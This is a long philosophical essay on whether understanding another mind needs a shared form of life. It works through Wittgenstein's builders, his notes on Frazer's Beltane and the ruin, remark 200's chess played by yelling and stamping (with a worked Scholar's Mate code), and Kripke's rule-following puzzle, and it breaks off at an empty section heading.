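# Does understanding another mind require a shared form of life? Wittgenstein's ruin and chess examples, Davidson's interpreter, and artificial minds

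## What is a form of life, and what would it mean to share one?

A form of life (in German, *Lebensform*) consists of the activities, reactions and needs within which a language has its use. In *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) used the term to present speaking as one part of what people do together. He thought that a word cut off from the rest of what they do has no use, like a lever taken out of its machine.

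If that is right, can someone who does not live as the speakers live understand what they mean? Several of Wittgenstein's examples suggest that this would be difficult. He said that we recognise a ruin as a former house because of our experience of human beings, and he asked whether chess carried out in yells and stamps would still count as a game. He also imagined an explorer among people whose language nobody has translated. The American philosopher Donald Davidson later argued that an interpreter could begin with far less in common with the speakers than these examples suggest. The dispute started with human strangers, but it extends to animals and to AI systems that converse.

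### The builders and their language-game

The *Investigations* consists of short numbered remarks, and Wittgenstein called it an album of sketches. It opens with a passage in which Augustine recalls learning to speak as a child by noticing which objects his elders named. Wittgenstein found in this a general picture of language, in which every word has a meaning and that meaning is the object the word stands for. He then described a very small language that fits the picture, in order to see what the picture leaves out.

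Wittgenstein imagines a builder, A, and his assistant, B, whose language has only four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam", one for each kind of building stone. A calls out a word, and B brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks the reader to think of this as a complete language, even as the whole language of a tribe. The tribe's children learn to fetch stones, to use the four words as they do so and to react to the words of others.

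When a teacher points at slabs and says "slab", a child may come to associate the word with the objects. But Wittgenstein observes that the same pointing would have produced a quite different understanding if the rest of the training had been different. If the teacher had trained the child to jump clear at the call, for instance, "Slab!" would be a warning. Wittgenstein compares the case with a brake. Connecting a rod to a lever sets up a brake only given the rest of the mechanism; without it, the lever "may be anything, or nothing". B shows his understanding of the call by what he does on hearing it. He may also picture a slab, but the builders don't use the word to produce images.

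Wittgenstein introduced the term "language-game" for cases like this. He applied it to the games by which children learn their first words, to primitive languages such as the builders', and to the whole made up of "language and the actions into which it is woven". This last use is the one that matters for the question of understanding. For example, "Five slabs" can be a report of how many slabs lie in a pile or an order to bring five. The words and even the tone of voice can be the same, so the difference must lie in the part the words play in what A and B are doing. Ordinary languages contain countless such games. Wittgenstein's own list includes reporting an event, guessing riddles, making a joke, translating, thanking, cursing, greeting and praying, and he adds that people take up new games and forget old ones.

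### From language-games to forms of life

A form of life is larger than a language-game. "To imagine a language means to imagine a form of life", Wittgenstein writes in remark 19, and in remark 23 he says that speaking is part of an activity, or of a form of life. Moyal-Sharrock (2015), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living*, stresses the words "part of". Speaking and giving orders belong to a form of life but are not themselves forms of life. Her example is the sentence "Don't cry", which makes sense because human beings sometimes cry. The sentence consoles where people comfort the grieving by asking them not to cry, but it can be a reprimand where people think it shameful for a man to cry. A listener who knew only the dictionary meanings of the words would miss the difference.

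The example of the builders illustrates the same point because it includes so little of their lives. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, doubts that anyone can coherently imagine their four words as a complete language, and he has the same doubt about Wittgenstein's imagined language of only orders and reports in battle. Do these soldiers hunt in silence? If they can say "Look out!" in a fight, why not in the forest, and how do they teach their children to say it? Hacker thinks this weakness is harmless because richer stories would serve the same purpose. It can even count in Wittgenstein's favour, since the questions that make the language look incomplete are all about how its speakers live.

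Wittgenstein never defined "form of life" and seldom used it. *Elucidating Forms of Life* (Boncompagni, 2015) counts five occurrences in the *Investigations* and traces each to its drafts. In the English *Brown Book* (1934–35), Wittgenstein asked readers to imagine a "culture" with no common word for light blue and dark blue. Its members call one "Cambridge" and the other "Oxford", and are inclined to answer "Nothing" if asked what the two have in common. When he reworked the text in German in 1936, he wrote *Lebensform* where he had written "culture". He later approved "way of living" as the English translation. *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life* (Boncompagni, 2022) suggests that he made the change because "culture" may not bring to mind the ordinary, practical things people do when they use words. The German word was already common among biologists, who used it of species, and writers on society,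 who used it of manners and customs. This helps explain why some readers of Wittgenstein have understood it biologically and others culturally.

### Agreement in form of life

The most difficult of the five passages concerns agreement. Wittgenstein notes that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule. An imagined objector then asks whether human agreement decides what is true or false. Wittgenstein replies that what human beings *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the *language* they use. He describes this as agreement "not in opinions but in form of life".

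Hacker explains the reply through measuring. Even if everybody accepts that a certain ruler is one metre long, they can't measure with it unless they also agree in what they do, laying it alongside a thing and reading off the length. In remark 242 Wittgenstein adds that the results must mostly agree too. If we all measured with rulers and never got the same result twice, the practice of measuring would die out, and so would the expression "one metre long".

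Two people who disagree about the length of a table can measure it again and find that one of them was wrong, because they agree in the practice of measuring. The table's length is still not decided by majority opinion. Wittgenstein says something similar about colour. He asks what right we would have to call people's words "red" and "blue" *our* colour words if one person called a flower red, another called it blue, and all their other judgements differed in the same way. He adds that there are differences of degree here, so people may share a form of life to a greater or lesser extent.

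A few lines earlier, Wittgenstein remarks that "what has to be accepted, the given" is forms of life. He has been considering how we would know that the ink on a page had not changed during a calculation. We could check by memory, or by other ways of calculating, but those checks would rest on further things we had not checked. In an earlier draft he listed some things we simply do, such as punishing certain actions, giving orders, describing colours and taking an interest in the feelings of others. Some readers have taken "accepted" as a defence of existing customs. Boncompagni reports that the American philosopher Stanley Cavell thought this reading superficial. The surrounding discussion supports him, since it is about where checking ends.

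### One human form of life, or many?

Wittgenstein's remarks give some support to both the view that all human beings have the same form of life and the view that it varies from one people and period to another.

According to Moyal-Sharrock, Newton Garver held that there is a single human form of life, rooted in biology, and that Wittgenstein meant to contrast it with the lives of dogs, cattle or fish. Wittgenstein says that commanding, questioning, recounting and chatting are as much a part of our natural history as walking, eating, drinking and playing. Elsewhere he asks whether a dog that believes its master is at the door could also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow. He concludes that only those who have mastered a language can hope, and he calls the signs of hope modifications of "this complicated form of life". Here he uses the singular and contrasts human life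 with an animal's.

Hacker defends the opposite reading, that there are as many human forms of life as there are cultures and epochs. He can point to the drafts in which Wittgenstein treats imagining a language as imagining a culture, and to Wittgenstein's use of the plural "forms of life". He also argues that much of what seems natural to us comes from training. We go on from 1,001 to 1,002 without a thought, yet some societies have been content to count to five and then say "many". Hacker says the Elizabethans surely did not share our form of life, although they spoke our language. But he thinks nobody can say in general where one form of life stops and another starts, because that depends on why one is asking.

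Moyal-Sharrock finds both positions too exclusive. Garver makes language the mark of the human form of life but denies that this form of life has a cultural component, although language is itself cultural. Hacker is right that people acquire much of their nature by training, but that doesn't mean they acquire nothing in common. All human communities have language, for example, though only some have algebra or parliamentary elections. Following Cavell and Gertrude Conway, she distinguishes the one human form of life from the many forms of human life within it. Everyone takes it for granted that people need to eat and can feel pain, but only some people take it for granted that a chicken's entrails foretell the future. Williams largely agrees in *The Human Form of Life*, though she thinks there are many forms of life only in a less profound sense. Wittgenstein may also have moved between the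 singular and plural views. Boncompagni finds him close to the plural view in the 1930s and closer to the singular one in his last notes.

The two-level view fits Wittgenstein's remarks better than either of its rivals, and it matters a great deal which level understanding requires. If understanding requires a shared culture, every historian and anthropologist faces an obstacle to understanding the people they study, but if it requires only the human form of life, that obstacle arises only with non-human minds.

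A third possibility is that the phrase does not describe anything in particular. Boncompagni argues that Wittgenstein had no theory of what forms of life are and used the phrase as a reminder to look at what surrounds our words. That may well be what he intended. But Williams objects that the phrase cannot direct anyone's attention unless it means something, and she seems right, since nobody could ask whether two creatures share a form of life if there were nothing for them to share.

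### What "understanding" can mean

Someone turning a radio dial might come across a talk programme in a language she has never heard. She would recognise at once that it was speech, and so that it meant something, but she would have no idea what. *Wittgenstein, Davidson, and Radical Interpretation* uses a case of this kind to argue that listening alone would never tell her. However well she learned to hear the patterns in the sounds, she could not connect them with things and events unless she had some independent idea of what the broadcasts were about.

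Now suppose that she moves to the country, learns the language and can translate any programme she hears. She can say what people mean, so in one ordinary sense she understands them, but Wittgenstein thought that she might still fail to understand them in another. He writes that someone who comes into a strange country with entirely strange traditions may master its language and yet not understand the people: "We cannot find our feet with them." She translates a joke correctly but cannot see why the room laughed, or she knows the words of an invitation but cannot tell whether her host expects her to come. She doesn't have this trouble because people's silent thoughts are hidden from her.

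A person can recognise that something has meaning without being able to say what it means, and can say what it means without being at home with the people who mean it. An argument about one of these achievements may therefore prove nothing about the others. Wittgenstein's remark about the strange country, for example, is not evidence that translation must fail there, because his traveller already speaks the language.

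### Sharing a form of life, and knowing about one

A historian of duelling can know about the duellists' way of living without taking part in it. From codes of honour, letters and trial records, she can tell that a stiff little note is a challenge, what apology would have satisfied its writer, and why his friends failed to arrange one. But she has never fought a duel, and she wasn't brought up to feel that a gentleman must answer an insult with a pistol.

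She only knows *about* the duellists' culture, but she shares the human form of life with them. She knows from her own life what it is to feel ashamed in front of others, to be afraid and to rely on a friend. It is hard to tell how much of her success she owes to this, so her case doesn't prove that knowledge alone is enough, even for saying what people meant. Nor does it show how an interpreter would fare who had the same documents but shared neither the duellists' culture nor the human form of life.

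Moyal-Sharrock takes a position between the two. She says we need not belong to a form of human life to understand it, but we must be able to share its perspective. This sounds right for the historian, though it is less clear how much sharing a perspective requires. It might require a capacity for the same feelings, or only the ability to work out how things look to someone who has them. An interpreter very unlike us might have that ability without being capable of the feelings.

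The other distinction is between needing a shared background to find out what something means and needing one for it to have a meaning at all. Suppose a farmer nods at a cattle auction, and the auctioneer takes the nod as a bid. A visitor who has never been to an auction thinks the farmer is greeting a friend. One might conclude that people need a background in common with the farmer to find out what his nod means, which is an evidential claim. The constitutive claim is that a nod, a word or a mark can have a meaning only against a shared background. On this view, if nobody had ever held an auction, the farmer's nod could not be a bid, whether or not anyone was there to interpret it. Both claims bear on Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, where *Wittgenstein, Davidson, and Radical Interpretation* separates what makes it correct to follow a rule in a certain way from how anyone can know that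 it is correct.

The two claims are easy to confuse, but they apply to different people. In the auction, the constitutive claim requires a practice among farmers and auctioneers. It requires nothing of the visitor, who might learn what nods do from a leaflet at the gate. So even if all meaning depends on some form of life, it does not follow that an interpreter has to share that form of life. The visitor's failure to recognize a bid also does not show that no bid was made.

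The question of whether understanding another mind requires a shared form of life has two versions, evidential and constitutive. The evidential question is whether an interpreter must take part in the other's form of life, or need only know about it, to recognise that the other means something, to say what it means, or to be at home with it. If taking part is necessary, a further question is whether sharing the human form of life is enough or whether the two must also share a culture. The constitutive question is whether a creature or machine that shared no form of life with anyone could mean anything.

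## How do we know that a heap of stones was once a house?

Wittgenstein's example of the ruin concerns how we find out what something was, so it bears on the evidential question. It comes from his notes on *The Golden Bough*, a comparative study of magic and religion by the Scottish anthropologist James Frazer. Stephan Palmié's translation of the notes, with the German on the facing pages, appears in *The Mythology in Our Language* (Wittgenstein, 2018). The ruin is in remark 45 in Palmié's numbering.

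Wittgenstein began writing about Frazer in June 1931. The ruin example comes from a later group of notes, written in pencil on odd bits of paper, that his translator Elizabeth Anscombe found after his death. Rush Rhees, who edited the notes, dated them to no earlier than 1936 and probably after 1948.

In 1931 Wittgenstein was angry with Frazer for treating magic as bad science, as if people performed rites because they held false beliefs about nature. He pointed out that a man who stabs an image of his enemy also builds his hut out of real wood and carves his arrows with skill. People who ask a rain-king for rain do so when the rainy season comes, not in the dry months, when they would most need his help. In the later notes Wittgenstein is calmer and mostly concerned with why a Scottish bonfire party should seem sinister. Clack (1999), in *Frazerian Reflections*, finds no vicious attacks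 in these notes and thinks they sometimes come close to Frazer's own comments on the roots of religion in human nature.

### The Beltane fire

Into the eighteenth century, people in the central Highlands of Scotland celebrated Beltane on the first of May by lighting bonfires on the hills where their cattle grazed. Frazer took his fullest description of the festival from John Ramsay, a landowner of that time. The company sang and danced round the fire, and towards the end the master of the feast shared out a large cake with a scalloped edge. Whoever got one particular piece became the Beltane *carline*, a term of great reproach. Some of the company seized him and pretended to put him into the fire, until the rest rescued him. For some time afterwards people spoke of him as dead.

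In the parish of Callander, blindfolded boys drew pieces of oatcake from a bonnet. They had blackened one piece with charcoal, and the boy who drew it had to leap three times through the flames. The parish minister called him the person "who is to be sacrificed to Baal", and had little doubt that people had once carried out such sacrifices. Frazer agreed, and Ben-Moshe's *On Wittgenstein's Notion of a Surveyable Representation* quotes his view that the pretended burning was "a mitigated survival" of an older custom of actually burning people.

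Wittgenstein asks what stops us from supposing that people had always celebrated Beltane in its recent form. He says we are inclined to answer that it is too senseless for anyone to have invented it like that. He compares this with seeing a ruin and saying that it must once have been a house, because nobody would put up such a heap of hewn and irregular stones. If asked how he knew, he could say only that his experience of people had taught him.

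Somebody cut the stones to shape, and nobody would do such hard work just to make a heap. People do cut stones to build walls, however, and walls can fall down and leave a heap. Similarly, it is hard to believe that anyone would invent a party game in which a guest is nearly put on the fire, but easier to believe that people might keep up the game after they had stopped burning anyone.

The comparison is imperfect, because people seldom cut stone without a purpose but often do things at parties just for fun. Wittgenstein considers the harmless explanation that the company drew lots for the fun of threatening someone with the fire. He admits that this would remove the mystery, except that Beltane differs in action and mood from ordinary games of the kind. The case for a grimmer origin therefore depends partly on a judgement about mood, which is hard to make from a few pages of description.

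Wittgenstein also doubted that one person could make up a festival. He writes that it would soon die out, or people would alter it until it suited some general inclination. In *Beltain*, Hansom describes performing for Edinburgh's Beltane Fire Society, which has put on large seasonal celebrations for nearly forty years. Its founders borrowed the dates from an old calendar but created the events themselves. The celebrations have lasted, so presumably they suit some general inclination. But a visitor who thought them too strange to be a recent invention would be wrong.

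### Ruins that were never houses

Wittgenstein adds that even when people build ruins, they take the form from collapsed houses. Eighteenth-century English landowners, for example, built broken towers and arches to improve the view. These sham ruins support his main point, since nobody would have thought of building them without having seen real buildings fall down. But they also show that the inference from a ruin to an earlier building can fail, because a walker who assumes that a sham tower was once a castle is mistaken, even though its shape comes from castles.

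Similarly, Highlanders who had heard of human sacrifice in sermons could have acted out a mock sacrifice at a party even if nobody in the glen had ever burnt anyone. Frazer's explanation requires the festival to descend from a real sacrifice, but its appearance shows only that it resembles one.

### Why the festival seems sinister

Wittgenstein also used the comparison to suggest that the story of Beltane can impress us without Frazer's hypothesis. Describing the festival would be enough, and he doubted that a listener must then draw a conclusion about its origin. When I see someone being killed, he suggested, it would be odd to say that I am impressed by the hypothesis that someone is being killed. In the same way, we usually see a heap of stones as a ruin without having to work out that it is one.

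In remark 42 Wittgenstein asks whether the Beltane festival was sinister in itself or would be so only if Frazer were right about its origin. He answers that the sinister quality belongs to its "inner nature", by which he means circumstances that a report of the festival leaves out, such as what kind of people took part, how they behaved at other times and what other games they played. Remark 44 consists of the single phrase "The environment of a way of acting". He made the same point with the builders' cry of "Slab!", whose meaning depended on what else the builders did. He also compares Beltane to a man who speaks sternly to somebody over a trifle. We can tell from the man's voice and face that he could be terrifying, without knowing anything about his past.

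Everything so far concerns the Highlanders, and an outsider with enough patience could find it out. But in remark 43 Wittgenstein turns to the spectator and asks why human sacrifice makes such a deep and sinister impression on us. He notes that the victim's suffering can't be the whole reason, since many illnesses cause as much suffering without making that impression. He concludes that we bring the sinister quality to the story from an experience within ourselves.

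Wittgenstein had made a similar suggestion in remark 31, from his 1931 notes. When he is angry, he sometimes hits the ground or a tree with his stick, although he does not believe that the ground is to blame or that hitting it will help. He calls this instinctive behaviour and says that all rites are of this kind. In his view, adding that his ancestors once thought hitting the ground was effective would explain nothing. Once he has connected a strange practice with an instinct of his own, he has the explanation he wanted.

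Dromm, in *Wittgenstein on Frazer and Explanation*, argues against reading Wittgenstein's example of the angry man with the stick as a biological theory of ritual. He points out that Wittgenstein objected to explaining such practices at all and said that research into the history of his instinct would be a separate inquiry. On Dromm's reading, the example helps us imagine ourselves in the place of someone performing the rite, and a story about origins can do the same even if it is false. Wittgenstein himself says the interesting thing is that one practice *could* have come from another, not that it did.

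That may be a good way to make a rite less strange, but it doesn't establish whether a heap of stones was once a house. If the stones never formed a house, the person who said they did was mistaken, however much the thought helped him.

### Would an outsider recognise the ruin?

Wittgenstein's phrase for the experience needed to recognise the ruin is *meine Erfahrung mit den Menschen*, literally "my experience with human beings". The phrase suggests years of dealing with people, but in those years he might have learnt only what a careful observer could have learnt by watching.

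An intelligent creature that needs no warmth or shelter, and has never lived in anything, could still learn to recognize a ruined house. If it had watched for centuries as people quarried stone, built houses, moved in, left and let the roofs fall in, it could tell from a new heap whether a house or a sheepfold had stood there, perhaps better than most of us could. It would go by the hearth and the width of the walls. This is ordinary induction from the kinds of heaps that different buildings have regularly left behind, and it would let the creature know about the human way of living without taking part in it.

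We are in much the same position with termites. A naturalist who finds an abandoned mound can say that it was once a nest and explain what the shafts were for. She shares very little with termites, but she doesn't need to imagine wanting a mound, because she or her colleagues have opened inhabited ones.

A geologist can recognise a rockfall without knowing anything about builders. She can see the scar on the cliff that the boulders came from and the way the slope has sorted them. If some of the stones had square corners and traces of mortar, she would look for another explanation. Recognising a ruin therefore depends partly on knowing what stones do when nobody interferes with them, and that knowledge has nothing to do with human life.

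A ruin is harder to identify when we know nothing about its builders. Suppose explorers on another planet find rows of closely fitting blocks, with other blocks lying on the ground beside them. They could reasonably conclude that something had shaped and stacked the blocks and that part of the stack had fallen. They could not yet call it a house, because a house is a place to live in and they would not know whether the builders slept, kept out the rain or wanted to be apart from one another. The rows might be a tomb, a fence or a by-product, like the spoil beside a mine. The explorers could easily make guesses based on their own habits, but that ease would not make the guesses more reliable.

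The explorers lack information that further digging might provide. Bones could show how large the builders were, and worn floors could show where they had walked. The example doesn't show that the explorers would have to live like the builders to tell what the rows were for.

Even if we recognise ruins at a glance, we may have learned to do so slowly, from evidence we no longer think about. A radiologist sees a fracture at a glance after years of training in which teachers pointed out fractures to her.

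There is another reason to doubt that kinship with the makers is enough by itself. Wittgenstein says we could invent many strange practices ourselves, and it would be an accident if nobody had followed them. He mentions that after Schubert's death his brother cut some of the scores into small pieces and gave them to favourite pupils. We understand this as an act of piety, but Wittgenstein says we would have understood it equally well as piety if the brother had locked the scores away untouched, or burnt them. If so, we cannot use fellow feeling to work out which of these three incompatible acts took place. Somebody who found only the ashes would not even know that the motive was piety, since people also burn things out of spite.

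### What history can correct

The strongest complaint about the notes on Frazer is that Wittgenstein undervalued evidence of this sort. He wrote that we need only put together correctly what we already know, and the satisfaction we sought from an explanation will come by itself. In *Wittgenstein's Non-Explanatory 'Craving', 'Discomforts' and 'Satisfactions'*, Cioffi admits he once admired this advice too uncritically, and asks how it could help someone reading about the Aztecs, who sacrificed thousands of people in a year. Writers have proposed nutritional, political and psychological explanations, and a reader cannot choose between them by rearranging what she already knows. Cioffi also quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who objects that a ritual's relation to *our* tendencies is irrelevant to what it meant to the people who performed it.

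Hacker has replied that we can find a ritual's symbolism intelligible only if we have a related tendency ourselves, but that having this tendency doesn't show whether an account of the ritual is true. Cioffi finds this convincing but denies that it was Wittgenstein's view. The position is sensible whoever held it. A person who has kissed a photograph may be quicker to see why others burn an effigy, but she still has to find out why a particular village burnt one.

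Clack raises a related worry that we run a great risk of misunderstanding other people if we consult our own behaviour instead of doing fieldwork. Ben-Moshe answers on Wittgenstein's behalf that comparing Beltane with similar practices lets us see it differently, and that this is a kind of seeing, not a conjecture about the past. But what we come to see in Beltane may not have been part of it for the Highlanders.

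Wittgenstein's own examples suggest that history matters more than he allowed, because in each a fact about the past changes how a practice strikes us. He imagines a festival at which men ride on one another's backs. It looks like harmless play, but we would see something darker in it if we learnt that many peoples had once held festivals at which they rode on slaves. He also imagines learning that people first baked the knobbed Beltane cake for a button-maker's birthday. The custom would then lose its depth, he says, unless its present form had some depth of its own.

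The evidence about Beltane only partly supports Frazer. Hansom traces the earliest written mention to an Irish glossary attributed to Cormac mac Cuilennáin, a king and bishop who died in 903. It explains the name as "lucky fire" and reports that druids made such fires with great incantations and drove cattle between them. The fires are therefore old, but the evidence for burning people is much weaker. Julius Caesar wrote that the Gauls filled huge wicker figures with living men and set light to them, but he had a conquest to justify, and Hansom reports that archaeologists have found no trace of such burnings in the region. Like the heap of stones that was once a house, Beltane seems to be the remains of something older, but of a rite involving cattle rather than human sacrifice.

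Wittgenstein noticed how readily people call a custom "obviously ancient" and asked how they know. He accepted that historians might prove them wrong about a single custom, but thought they would remain sure of the general rule. Bonfire Night should make them less sure. Every fifth of November, people in Britain light fires and burn a straw man, a custom that looks at least as old and as sinister as Beltane. According to a review of the historian Ronald Hutton's *The Stations of the Sun* on the blog From the Heart of Europe, Hutton found that the custom began as a commemoration of the 1605 plot to blow up Parliament.

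Frazer may even have supplied some of the experience Wittgenstein appealed to. According to *Lighting up time* in the London Review of Books, *The Golden Bough* popularised the theory that modern folk rituals came directly from ancient pagan ones. Frazer can't have supplied all of it, because the minister of Callander suspected human sacrifice a century earlier, although an educated clergyman could have got that idea from reading Caesar.

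### Arguing from living peoples and from good design

Archaeologists often have less evidence than a heap of squared stones. They may find a ring of holes in the soil around a patch of burnt earth and conclude that posts in the holes once held up the roof of a house. They reach such conclusions by analogy with peoples whose houses somebody has seen and described. The archaeologists need not have lived in such a house themselves. Some archaeologists have distrusted these arguments because people who draw analogies can make the past look like what they already know.

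The philosopher Alison Wylie has defended such analogies. She holds that an analogy is weak if it depends only on how many features two things share, and stronger if there is reason to think those features are connected. The holes are good evidence of a roof because a heavy roof needs support wherever people build one. Archaeologists can also compare many peoples instead of one, and check the site for other things a house should have left behind.

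These checks work less well for finding out what people thought. Hansom reports that excavators at the Hill of Uisneach in Ireland found large deposits of ash and charred animal bone, which suggested ritual rather than feasting. It is easy to show that fire burnt the bones, but much harder to show that the people round the fire were performing a rite, because feasts also leave ash and bones, and many rites include a feast. Some past ways of living may also have no parallel among known peoples.

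The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends asking what an object would have been well designed to do. His examples include the Antikythera mechanism, a set of ancient Greek bronze gears that divers recovered from a shipwreck. The gears turn at rates that match the motions of heavenly bodies, so the device would have been a good model of the heavens. It probably was one, although its maker left no explanation. An interpreter needs to understand gears and astronomy to reach this conclusion, and an outsider might understand both better than we do.

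The interpreter must also assume that the maker was competent and wanted what the object does well. This assumption is hard to apply to a sham ruin. It has no roof, and its staircase may lead nowhere, so it would make a very bad house. It looks very good from across a lake, but only someone who knew that people enjoy looking at ruins would think of that as its purpose. Most of us know this because we enjoy it ourselves. An outsider would have to learn it from the landowner's letters, or notice that the tower stands exactly where it looks best from the drawing-room windows.

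## Is it still chess if the moves are made by yelling and stamping?

A sham tower and a real ruin can look alike from a distance, but they differ in what people once did with the stones. Wittgenstein raises a similar difficulty about games in remark 200 of the *Investigations*. He first imagines two people who look exactly like chess players but may not be playing chess. He then imagines yelling and stamping that looks nothing like chess but corresponds to it move for move.

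### The two halves of remark 200

The first two people belong to a tribe that has no games. Wittgenstein imagines them sitting at a chessboard and going through the moves of a game with "all the appropriate mental accompaniments", so they have whatever thoughts and feelings a player would have. He writes that if we saw them, we would say they were playing chess, but he doesn't add that we would be right.

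Wittgenstein then imagines a game of chess translated by definite rules into actions that we do not ordinarily associate with a game. Two people yell and stamp their feet, and suitable rules would translate their performance back into chess. He ends the remark by asking whether we would still be inclined to say that they were playing a game, and what right we would have to say so.

It is unclear who these two people are. Raatzsch (1993) sets out two possibilities in *Philosophical Investigations 206*. The German commentator Eike von Savigny takes them to be the same two members of the tribe without games. If so, they are not playing anything, and the stamping only removes the appearance of chess that misled us before. But Wittgenstein says they yell and stamp "instead of playing the form of chess that we are used to", which suggests they are playing an unfamiliar form of it. In that case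 they must come from a people who have games.

Raatzsch leaves the choice open. He thinks we would not be inclined to call the performance a game on either reading, because it looks so unlike one. But he distinguishes what we are inclined to say from what we have a right to say. If von Savigny has identified the two people correctly, our reluctance is justified, and if he hasn't, we are failing to recognise a real game.

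Yelling and stamping cannot by themselves stop a game from being chess. Gustafsson (2014), in *Wittgenstein on using language and playing chess*, imagines players who draw a board in the sand and use a hat as a bishop and an old shoe as a king. If they are one object short, they can agree that a bishop is on a certain square and remember where it goes. Blindfold players call out their moves without a board or pieces, so a visitor who didn't know their language would hear two people making noises at each other. Gustafsson concludes that the physical pieces are only aids to memory.

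Wittgenstein says in remark 33 that a move in chess depends on the circumstances that we call "playing a game of chess". It does not consist in pushing a piece across a board or in what the player thinks and feels while doing so. In remark 31, someone points to a piece and tells a learner, "This is the king." The learner finds out from these words how to use the piece only if he already knows what a piece in a game is, perhaps because he has played simpler board games or watched other people play them. A man from the tribe without games would learn only what the object is called.

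In remark 205 an imagined objector replies that intending to play doesn't seem to require any custom. Two people, the objector says, could play chess in a world with no other games, and could even start a game and be interrupted. Wittgenstein asks how the rules would be present in their minds. Nobody runs through the rule for castling before saying "Let's play chess", yet that rule is part of what the speaker proposes. Wittgenstein had already said in remark 197 that the words are connected to the rules by the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it. The two people in the tribe without games have no such list, teaching or practice.

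The objector is right that somebody must have played the first game, but that game need not have been anything like chess. People could have begun with rough play, fallen into habits and then started to complain when someone broke them. It is much harder to say what would make it true that two people were playing a complete game of chess, castling included, if nobody had ever played a game before.

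### Scholar's Mate in stamps and yells

Wittgenstein doesn't say how the translation would work, but it is easy to construct one. Chess players letter the board's eight columns, or files, from a to h and number its eight rows, or ranks, from 1 to 8. Suppose a player stamps to give the file and yells to give the rank, first for the square a piece leaves and then for the square it reaches. To move a pawn from e2 to e4, White stamps five times, yells twice, stamps five times and yells four times.

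Scholar's Mate is a short game that beginners often lose. White brings out a bishop and the queen, Black overlooks the threat, and White checkmates on the seventh move, counting both players' moves.

| Player | Move | Stamps, yells, stamps, yells | Legal moves available |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | pawn, e2 to e4 | 5, 2, 5, 4 | 20 |
| Black | pawn, e7 to e5 | 5, 7, 5, 5 | 20 |
| White | bishop, f1 to c4 | 6, 1, 3, 4 | 29 |
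| Black | knight, b8 to c6 | 2, 8, 3, 6 | 29 |
| White | queen, d1 to h5 | 4, 1, 8, 5 | 33 |
| Black | knight, g8 to f6 | 7, 8, 6, 6 | 28 |
| White | queen takes pawn, h5 to f7 | 8, 5, 6, 7 | 43 |

The whole game takes 142 stamps and yells. Someone who had written down the code could listen from the next room and follow the game on a board.

The fit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 64 squares, so a player can name 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs of different squares, and only 20 to 43 of these are legal moves at any turn in this game. If forty were legal at every turn, a random pair would be legal about one time in a hundred, and seven random pairs in a row would all be legal about once in a hundred trillion attempts. A coincidence is even less likely than that, because the calculation assumes that the noises come in groups that name pairs of squares, and most noise would not.

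A listener who had fixed the code in advance could therefore be almost certain that the performance had something to do with chess. She could not yet tell whether the two people were playing, because they might have memorised the sequence and be performing it as a dance.

### Codes made up afterwards

Now suppose the listener had no code in advance. She hears seven noises from a kitchen: a kettle whistles, a spoon drops, someone coughs, a door slams, a dog barks, a tap runs and a plate breaks. Afterwards she draws up a table in which the kettle means e2 to e4, the spoon means e7 to e5, and so on down to the plate, which means queen takes pawn on f7. This table translates the noises into the moves of Scholar's Mate.

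She could do the same with any seven noises. She could also have matched the kitchen noises with a different opening, or with seven moves in draughts. The table contains the whole game, and the noises contribute only their order.

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what makes a physical object carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, even a rock, passes through enough different states for someone to pair them with the steps of any computation. John Searle said that the wall behind him was running the word-processing program WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements matched the program's structure. If any mapping will do, every object carries out every computation, and any noisy activity counts as a game of chess.

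Wittgenstein's phrase "suitable rules" therefore needs some restriction, such as requiring the code to be much simpler than the performances it translates. The stamping code takes a sentence to state and covers every square, whereas the table for the kitchen noises needs a new line for each noise. It would also help to settle on the code before listening to the next game. If the two people start again and the same code yields another series of legal moves, it has passed a test it could have failed. The table for the kitchen noises can't be used to predict what will follow the breaking plate.

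The listener should also ask what would have happened if one player had done something else. In Scholar's Mate, Black loses by moving a knight to f6 when the queen is threatening f7. She should ask whether Black would have replied differently if White had left the queen on its starting square. Two dancers would carry on with their steps whatever happened. For the silent pair at the board, Raatzsch suggests trying to play a game with one of them. The listener could similarly stamp out an unexpected move and wait for an answer.

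### Kripke's puzzle about rules

These checks don't rule out every alternative. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learnt to continue a series by adding two. He does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When his teacher protests, he says he went on in the same way. He naturally understood the instruction as we would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000", and so on.

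The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into a puzzle about meaning. *Wittgenstein on the Social Character of Language* (Pinto, 1999) explains it through "quaddition", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only calculated with numbers below 57, his past sums fit both operations. Kripke asks a constitutive question, what makes it true that he meant addition by the plus sign, and an evidential one, how that fact could justify him in saying so.

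The same puzzle arises for the people who stamp. Every game so far might fit both chess and a variant in which bishops move like knights after the two-hundredth move. The variant needs no change in the code, so the listener can't rule it out by insisting on a simple code. She could wait for a game long enough to test it, but there will always be another variant that differs from chess only in a situation that hasn't come up.

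As a problem about evidence, this is no worse than the one scientists face whenever they draw a general law from finitely many observations. They prefer the simpler law and give it up if it fails. But the pupil shows that what seems simple may depend on a person's natural reactions. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist. A stranger who reacted like that might try the wrong rules first. She could still correct herself by looking at new cases, though it might take a long time.

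The constitutive problem is harder. We can't solve it by saying that the player has interpreted the rule in the ordinary way, because somebody could interpret that interpretation differently. In remark 201 Wittgenstein concludes that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that it shows itself in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. Peter's *Reflections on Rule-Following* attributes a similar reading to John McDowell, that not all understanding is interpretation. Wittgenstein's example is a signpost. A person goes by a signpost only where people regularly use signposts, and he doesn't first have to choose among theories of what the arrow means.

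Some philosophers, including Kripke, have taken this to mean that a community sets the standard for each of its members. Pinto thinks most recent commentators deny that Wittgenstein held this view. Both sides can agree that training and custom distinguish a chess player from somebody whose movements happen to fit the rules. If so, whether the stamping is chess depends partly on training and custom, not only on the sequence of stamps.

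### A rite with the rules of chess

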